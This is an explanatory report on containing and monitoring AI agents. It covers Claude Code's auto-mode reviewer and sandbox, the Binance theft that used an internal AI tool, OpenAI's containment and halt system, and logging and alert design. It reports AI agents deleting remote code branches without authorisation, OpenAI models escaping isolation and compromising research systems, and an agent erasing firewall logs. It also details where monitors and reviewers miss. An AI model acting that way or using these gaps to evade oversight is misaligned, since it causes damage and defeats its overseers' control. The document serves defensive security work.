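Claude Code can also have another model decide whether to approve requests. In this "auto mode", requests that can't change anything, such as file searches, go ahead immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later in the project's version history. Most other requests, including commands and web access, go to the reviewing model.

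In auto mode, Claude Code keeps the user's own allow rules but drops those it recognises as letting the agent run any code, such as rules that give blanket access to the command line. Many users set up such rules to avoid prompts, but the commands that could do the most damage would then bypass the reviewer. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of these rules is bound to be incomplete.

The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a request, the second reconsiders it more carefully and may let it through. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's requests but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It is instructed to judge whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help the user's goal.

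After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and prompts the user. If no user is present, it ends the session instead. An operator who runs an agent overnight therefore needs an alert for sessions that end this way, or the company may not learn until morning that a job such as a backup was not done.

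Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Size | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real requests from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked 8.5% | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions from real sessions | 52 | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

An agent overreaches when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. In one incident logged by Anthropic, an agent misread an instruction and deleted code branches from a remote repository.

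A 17 per cent miss rate on 52 actions means about nine misses. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. The set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to notice and label it. Anthropic drew the 52 from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The artificial set is much larger and gives a more precise figure, but it contains only invented cases of a single kind of harm.

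The second stage removes most of the wrong blocks, but it also raises the miss rate on overreaching actions from 6.6 to 17 per cent. An operator with more to lose could instead send everything the first stage flags to a person and accept the extra interruptions.

These tests don't show whether the reviewer is better or worse than a tired human. Some of the 52 actions came from employees' own refusals, so the set favours the employees. Anthropic judges auto mode to be a substantial improvement for users who had turned prompts off altogether, and arguably a step back for those who read every prompt carefully. The company says auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, which would include most companies' backups. The reviewer in these tests ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the results may differ with a later model.

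### A command's name and its effects

Claude Code's permission rules apply to the agent's requests, not to the processes those requests start. When a person or a model approves a request to run a backup program, the rules do not constrain the program once it is running. A flaw in the program could then cause it to overwrite payroll records even though every rule worked correctly.

Deny rules, which refuse commands by their wording, have a similar limit. The course slides describe them as guardrails against accidents, not as a security boundary. Lists of permitted commands can also have gaps. According to MITRE's record of CVE-2026-22708, published in January 2026, a coding tool's allowlist did not apply to every command until the tool's maker fixed the flaw.

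A sandbox limits what a command can do when it runs. In Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system restricts which files a command can change and what it can reach over the network, and applies the same restrictions to every program the command starts. The limits hold even when the agent is wrong about what a command will do. The user has to turn this sandbox on. Codex has a sandbox on by default, which lets the agent write in the project folder and blocks network access.

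To apply least privilege to the backup program, the operator can let it read the company's data, write only to the backup store, and connect only to the machine that holds the store. The flaw then can't overwrite the payroll records, whatever triggers it. It could still damage older backups, so the company should keep some copies that the program can't change. Restoring files requires write access to the originals, but restores are rare, so the operator can grant that access separately and have a person approve it each time.

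Sandboxes also reduce the number of prompts, since a user has less reason to check a command that can't do much harm. Anthropic added sandboxing features to Claude Code in October 2025 and described them in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). In internal use, Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent. The reduction may be larger or smaller at other organisations, depending on how often their agents need something outside the sandbox.

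An 84 per cent cut in prompts would leave a user who sees 100 a day with 16. If the user had been spending ten seconds on each prompt, they could now spend about a minute on each without taking more time overall. A minute is enough to read most commands properly. Anthropic gives approval fatigue as one of its reasons for setting boundaries in advance.

It also matters which prompts the sandbox removes, and the 84 per cent figure doesn't show this. At the 93 per cent approval rate, the user would have refused 7 of the original 100 prompts. If all 7 are among the 16 left, the user will refuse almost half of the remaining prompts, and each prompt becomes a real warning. If the sandbox removes prompts without regard to risk, only about 1 of the 7 will remain, and the company depends on the sandbox to contain the other 6 actions.

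A sandbox restricts only the parts of an agent that run inside it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the command sandbox restricts commands, but the agent's built-in file tools and its connections to other services still run directly on the user's machine. A user can confine those too by running the whole agent in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) or a similar container. The documentation adds that isolation reduces the impact of a breach but doesn't remove the risk. An agent with network access can still leak anything it can read, and an agent allowed to change the project folder can still damage the project.

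Anthropic prefers to set firm limits on files, networks and running programs rather than rely only on prompts or the model's own restraint, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026). The company revised its designs after failures, some of them through network routes it had permitted. Even a well-built sandbox has approved openings, which need as much scrutiny as any other approved component.

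### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, calls it the biggest hack in crypto history and attributes it to North Koreans. The thieves used, among other things, an AI tool belonging to Binance.

Binance published its first findings on 3 November. The intrusion had begun in June, and the thieves got into engineers' computers through a tampered software download and a fake recruitment process. Internal AI tools then helped them reach the devices of the exchange's wallet engineers (EconoTimes, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*, 2026). From there they reached a service that authorises transfers.

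Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, dated the use of an AI tool to 20 October, nine days before the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal argued that the victim's AI was what made the attack new, rather than the attacker's. Segal said the other steps were conventional and that one relied on an overly broad permission. Segal sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so a theft involving fake interviews is good publicity for Cybore. But the point about the AI tool doesn't promote that product, and it agrees with Binance's own findings.

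The case is weaker evidence about AI agents than the headlines suggest. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that Binance's account is preliminary and does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft. People directed the theft, and the tool was one step among several. The thieves might have found another way to the same computers, so nobody can say how much of the loss Binance would have avoided without the tool.

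After the theft, Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals and promised to use its emergency fund and its own money to cover all losses (Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October). By 3 November the company and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of the total, though frozen assets have not necessarily been recovered. Binance also rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). On 26 November, four weeks after the theft, it announced that withdrawals were working again.

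Two days later, co-CEO Yi He said that Binance had loosened some employees' permissions during the year's push to adopt AI and would now tighten them. Staff will get only the information their jobs require, and three outside companies will audit the exchange's security. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) does not link any particular loosened permission to the theft. But the temptation to loosen permissions is common, because an AI tool becomes more useful with every system it can reach. A company in a hurry to adopt AI will tend to widen access first and review it later.

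The hijacked tool was approved in-house software, so a monitor that trusted programs because of their origin would have had no reason to inspect it. As with the confused deputy, the change was in who was giving the tool instructions.

### OpenAI's limits on models in training

The tightest published limits on AI agents apply to models still in training. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in July 2026, during internal security tests, the company's models got past isolation controls and compromised parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then strengthened its containment and described the result on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

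OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three layers of isolation. A sandbox limits what the model can do, a virtual machine separates the work from the computer it runs on, and a boundary around the group of computers blocks internet access. OpenAI reasons that training methods can't yet guarantee good behaviour by themselves, so the limits must hold even if the model misbehaves.

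OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to get through the containment. A sandbox is software too, so an inspection at installation goes out of date like any other approval, and continual testing is needed to keep the evidence recent. The tests can reveal only weaknesses that the testing models can find, which is presumably why OpenAI uses its strongest ones.

A central system can stop a model's output if something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a maximum of 35 seconds between the decision to intervene and the halt. The delay exists because the computers store each permission to run and wait a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is working to shorten this delay. The halt acts on the shared machinery that runs the models, so it works even in experiments that have no stop button of their own.

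The 35 seconds do not include the time people need to decide. On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after two and a half hours. A halt that takes 35 seconds would have saved little of that time. Under rules OpenAI described in August, it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so about an hour can pass before the 35 seconds begin.

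### The work that limits prevent

OpenAI has disclosed more than most companies about the burden of containment. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to its research, without giving a sum. For two weeks, OpenAI paused one kind of training on models it planned to release. In August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. Monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. After the September incident, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

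Some of these drawbacks are temporary, since a job needs to move to a secure system only once. The lack of internet access is a lasting one, because a model that will later search the web for its users can't train on the live web, and copies of web pages are probably a poorer substitute for some tasks. Control Room also has a lasting drawback. OpenAI built it to halt model output if the tool itself fails, so a fault in it stops research even when every model is behaving well. That is a sensible choice for a model nobody fully trusts, but a hospital's booking system might need to keep running when a safeguard fails.

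OpenAI relaxes the strictest limits when its staff start using a model for ordinary work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, because it would be of little use without them. The company describes this step as a large change in risk. It tests the model's behaviour beforehand, monitors all of its use, and generally requires employees who work with Codex to use an automatic review of risky actions. OpenAI therefore relies mainly on isolation while a model is in training, and much more on reviewers and monitors once staff use it for work.

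Ordinary operators face the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. How much a sandbox interferes with the work depends on the task. Blocking the open web doesn't affect a nightly backup, which never uses it. An agent that compares suppliers' prices can't do its job without the web, so the operator would do better to let it read the web and deny it access to the payroll.

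A rough calculation can help with cases in between. Suppose an engineer, at $80 an hour, spends 20 hours a year maintaining narrow limits on the backup agent, and losing the company's records would cost $2 million. The limits cost $1,600 a year, so they save money on average if they lower the yearly chance of that loss by more than 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,250. No published data would let an operator calculate the real chance for an AI agent, but the operator only has to judge whether the reduction is larger than 1 in 1,250, which is much easier than estimating its exact size.

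When a limit blocks necessary work, the operator can widen access for that task and set a time for that access to end. If the backup agent needs the network for an hour to download a repaired version of the program, it should lose network access after that hour.

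## Watching what approved components do

If a flaw makes the backup program overwrite the payroll records, the program is still signed and on the allowlist, and the agent still has permission to run it. A monitor should therefore check whether this use of the program is expected and what it affected, as well as whether the program is approved.

The company expects the backup program to start at 1 a.m. as scheduled, read its files and write to the backup store. If the agent starts the program at 3 p.m. because a stranger's email asked for a copy of the files, the program may work perfectly, but the use is unexpected and the agent has become a confused deputy. If the program starts on schedule and then overwrites the payroll records, the use is expected, so the problem can be detected only from the effect.

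Watching the effects of approved software can catch some zero-day exploits, because detecting a changed payroll file doesn't require knowing about the flaw that was exploited. But an effect is visible only after it has happened, and somebody must be able to tell it apart from the changes ordinary work produces.

### What to record

Each use of a tool by an agent is a "call". To judge a call, the monitor needs at least four facts about it, shown here for an ordinary night:

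| What to record | Entry for the backup | What it helps the monitor find |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the request | The IT department's schedule, through the maintenance agent | A request from someone without authority |
| The task | Nightly backup | A call that doesn't serve the task |
| The component and version | Backup program, May version, with the file's digest | Use of a version with a known flaw |
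| The result | 40,000 files read and copied to the store, no other files changed | Damage outside the task |

A log entry that names only the agent doesn't identify who made the request. In a scenario from ASD's ACSC, an intruder acts through a company's purchasing agent, and the logs look legitimate because the actions carry a trusted agent's identity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the whole chain of delegation at the time of the call. If an employee gives one agent a task and that agent passes it to another, the record should name the employee and both agents.

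The recorded version should be the one that actually ran. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research system for auditing agents. The system takes a similar precaution with AI models by recording both the model the researcher requested and the one the provider reports, because a model's name may not always refer to the same underlying model. If the backup program's exact version is on record, an operator who learns of a flaw in that version can list every night it ran and check what it changed.

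The monitor needs evidence from outside the agent to check the result of a component's action. ASD's ACSC notes that tools may act beyond what the agent's own monitoring covers, and recommends comparing agents' reports with system logs. If a backup program overwrote a payroll file but reported success, the operating system's record of file changes would still show the overwrite.

Organisations need to keep these records for a long time. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, from ASD's ACSC, says that an incident can take up to 18 months to discover and that default storage periods are often too short. Even 18 months of records would not have covered the 917 days between the disclosure of the old backup driver's flaw and Microsoft's block.

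Detailed records take up space and may contain private data. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing digests of a tool's inputs and outputs instead of their content. An investigator can use a digest to confirm that a particular file passed through the tool, but can't reconstruct the file from it. Digests are therefore most useful when the company keeps the original files elsewhere.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

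ASD's ACSC describes an agent that installs security updates and has write access across its company's computers. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. It has no harmful aim and uses only approved access, but it erases the evidence in the logs. ASD's ACSC therefore advises operators to give agents no write access to logs, and to hold any request to delete logs until a person reviews it.

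CISA (2024) recommends sending logs to a separate central store where nobody can alter an entry after it arrives. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also recommends linking the entries in a chain, with each containing a digest of the one before. If someone changes an entry, its digest no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controlled the whole store could recalculate every digest, so the operator should also keep a recent digest outside the store.

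This protection starts only when an entry reaches the store. If the agent writes its own entries, the store will preserve any false ones too, so separate software should write them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building the logging and operators responsible for protecting it. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep the records consistent.

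### A test with 773 signed drivers

Windows drivers again provide some of the best published evidence on watching approved components. Public services that test suspicious programs may record that a program loaded a driver, but not what the program then did with it. Monzani, Parata and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling BYOVD Threats*, built a system that records both.

The researchers ran each program in a virtual machine and monitored it from the software that runs the virtual machine. Because the monitor was outside the virtual machine, they assumed that a program inside could not tamper with it. The monitor traced each request from the program through the driver to its effect in the kernel. It flagged a driver when it detected a complete sequence from a list of suspicious behaviours, such as shutting down protected security software.

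The researchers tested 8,779 malware samples associated with 773 signed drivers, though they class 5,530 of the samples as potentially benign because fewer than six antivirus products flagged them. Each sample ran for two minutes. Most samples loaded no driver in that time, so only 224 of the 773 drivers loaded.

Of those 224 drivers, 118 had not been reported as vulnerable before. The system flagged 48 of them, and manual checks confirmed that seven were vulnerable, although the detailed results include only six confirmed cases of abuse. One of the seven was an old Microsoft driver with a flaw known since 2010. The researchers reported all seven to Microsoft and the other makers but had received no response by July 2025.

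The other 41 flagged drivers may still be dangerous. The researchers say that some need further analysis because misusing them would be more complicated. But a flag doesn't prove that a driver is dangerous. The most common warning sign, an unusual change to the protection of an area of memory, can result from poor programming, and it was the only one found in 391 of the 442 samples with suspicious behaviour in this group.

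Some effects are much stronger evidence. Among samples that used drivers already known to be vulnerable, 45 shut down protected security software, and 42 of those were each flagged by more than 49 antivirus products. Of the 171 that showed only the memory warning, 23 were flagged by that many. Antivirus products respond to everything a program does, so these counts don't prove that it misused the driver. But a monitor should give more weight to an effect that legitimate programs almost never need than to a technique that careless programmers also use.

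The absence of a warning is weak evidence of safety. Of the 106 known vulnerable drivers that loaded, 62 showed no suspicious behaviour. Some programs may never have misused their driver, and others may have been waiting for a user to click something. The system also didn't track one common kind of memory misuse, because doing so would have slowed the machine too much.

The study concerns collected malware in a laboratory, not live systems or AI agents, so its figures don't indicate how often an agent's tools will misbehave. An operator can still place the observer outside the watched system and follow each request through to its effect, as the study did.

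### Why misuse looks like ordinary work

Many intruders use the administrative tools already on a system instead of bringing their own software, which security specialists call "living off the land". CISA and its partner agencies explain that these tools, like the drivers in ESET's survey, have trusted file hashes or signatures, and that administrators use them for legitimate work. A log entry showing that someone copied a database looks much the same whether the purpose was maintenance or theft.

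Approving a tool can make its misuse harder to see. According to CISA, makers of security products may assume approved tools are safe, and administrators sometimes ask for exceptions so the products won't block their work. CISA's own test teams, which imitate intruders, frequently misuse such tools, and defenders rarely detect it.

CISA's main remedy is a baseline, a description of normal use that the monitor can compare new activity against. For an administrator's account, it would cover the person's usual tools, commands, working hours and machines. CISA says automated tools should have predictable limits on when they run and what they can affect, so a nightly backup is a good candidate for a baseline.

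Suppose the backup normally runs between 1 and 3 a.m., reads about 40,000 files and writes only to the store. If it changes 12 payroll files one night, the monitor can flag the change even though the command was the usual one. But if the company buys a competitor and the number of files doubles, the monitor may flag that too. In its logging guidance, ASD's ACSC lists warning signs such as large exports of data, cleared logs and changes to security software, but cautions that any of them may be legitimate.

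A baseline is harder to set for an agent whose work varies. ASD's ACSC notes that agents may act differently even with identical prompts. The operator can set a baseline for each task instead of each agent. For example, the monitor would compare a backup with earlier backups, whichever agent runs it. New tasks have no history, so somebody should review their first runs closely.

Whoever sets the baseline also needs to understand the work being monitored. CISA found that security staff who work separately from the IT department can't establish what normal behaviour is. If misuse is already under way when recording starts, it may become part of the baseline, and the monitor will then treat it as normal.

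Single calls can also be misleading. OpenAI argues that judging individual actions is no longer enough for agents that work for hours or days. An agent might read customer records for a report, compress a folder to save space and send a file to a supplier. Each step is ordinary, but if that file is the compressed folder and it contains the customer records, the agent has leaked them. The monitor can detect this only if the log links the three calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes such links as the most expensive part of the log to record and search at scale.

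### A thousand false alarms a day

When misuse is rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 calls a day, of which 10 are misuse. Suppose also that its monitor catches 90 per cent of misuse and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate calls. It will raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. At five minutes per alarm, checking a day's alarms will take a person about 84 hours.

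In general, if a share *b* of calls is misuse, and the monitor catches a share *d* of misuse and wrongly flags a share *f* of legitimate calls, then:

*share of alarms that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)*

In this example, a monitor that caught all misuse would add only one true alarm a day. Halving the false alarm rate would remove about 500 false alarms a day, which would probably help the reviewers more.

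CISA's test teams found organisations with more alerts than their staff could handle. A better way to reduce the number than exempting approved tools is to flag calls based on the harm they could do. Exempting approved tools is quickest, but the monitor would then miss any misuse of them.

Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 calls are high-consequence, meaning they could delete important records, send data outside the company or change permissions. If all 10 misuses are among them, a monitor that reviews just those 2,000 calls still catches 9 misuses and raises only about 20 false alarms.

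| Calls the monitor reviews | Misuses caught | False alarms | Time to check the alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 9 | About 1,000 | 84 hours |
| 2,000 high-consequence calls that include all 10 misuses | 9 | About 20 | 2.4 hours |
| 2,000 high-consequence calls that include 6 of the 10 | 5.4 on average | About 20 | 2.1 hours |

The benefit depends on all the misuse being among the high-consequence calls. If four of the ten misuses are in other calls, the monitor never checks them and catches only about five. A flawed component can easily cause misuse in calls that look harmless. For example, a request to format a report could destroy records if the tool has a flaw and can write to every folder. The operator should therefore classify a call by what the component could reach if it misbehaved. A tool in a narrow sandbox can reach less, so fewer of its calls belong in the high-consequence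 group.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor is equally accurate on both kinds of call, but legitimate high-consequence calls may look suspicious more often. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5 per cent of them, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, still only a tenth of the original number.

To test the classification, the operator can run the monitor on a random 1 per cent of the other 98,000 calls. This adds about 10 false alarms a day. If four misuses a day occur among those calls, the monitor will catch one about every four weeks. That is too slow to prevent harm, but the operator would learn that some calls are in the wrong category. The company should also keep records of the calls it doesn't review, so an investigator can examine them later.

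### Blocking beforehand or reviewing afterwards

A monitor can hold a call until someone has checked it, or let it run and review it later. The choice depends mainly on whether the operator can undo the result and how much harm could occur before the review.

If a fault affects 200 customer records a minute and a reviewer stops it after 30 minutes, it will have affected 6,000 records. If the program overwrote them, the company can restore them from the previous night's copy and lose only the changes made since, but if the program sent them to a stranger, the company cannot undo the disclosure.

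When sessions are reviewed only after they end, a harmful action can go unexamined for longer than the stated review time. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system checked its coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of their ending. A harmful action in the first minute of a three-hour session could therefore go almost three and a half hours without review.

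The ability to undo an action can also expire. If the backup store keeps old copies for 30 days, a reviewer who discovers the overwritten records on day 31 can no longer restore them. The operator should schedule reviews well before the copies are deleted.

| Action | Can the operator undo it? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Add a new copy to the backup store | Yes | Review afterwards |
| Overwrite a record that has a recent copy | Yes, while the copy exists | Review before the copy expires |
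| Delete the only copy of a record | No | Hold for approval |
| Send customer data outside the company | No | Hold for approval |

ASD's ACSC recommends classifying an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It adds that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

Holding calls also does harm when the monitor is wrong. In the earlier example, about 20 legitimate calls a day would have to wait for a person. A backup held at 1 a.m. might not run until staff arrive at 8. Logging guidance from ASD's ACSC warns that systems that automatically block suspected intrusions can interrupt critical industrial equipment, and advises against using them on such equipment unless they are tailored to it. Its guidance on agents includes a less disruptive option, automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves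 unexpectedly. The agent could then keep reading files but not delete any until a person has checked.

Automatic checks also use computing power. OpenAI's use about a fifth as much as the work they monitor. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not say what share of its computing it monitors, so the total computing power used for the checks is unknown.

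A check before an action also can't observe the action's effects. Even a careful reviewer, such as Anthropic's automatic one, can't foresee what an undisclosed flaw will do, so the operator still has to review the results.

For some tasks, the operator can examine the result before it becomes permanent. The backup software can restore files to a temporary folder, and the monitor can compare them with the originals before replacing anything. The operator can also keep deleted files in a holding area for 30 days. Both methods need extra storage, and the temporary folder delays the work. Neither helps once data has left the company, so the monitor has to check calls that send data out before they run.
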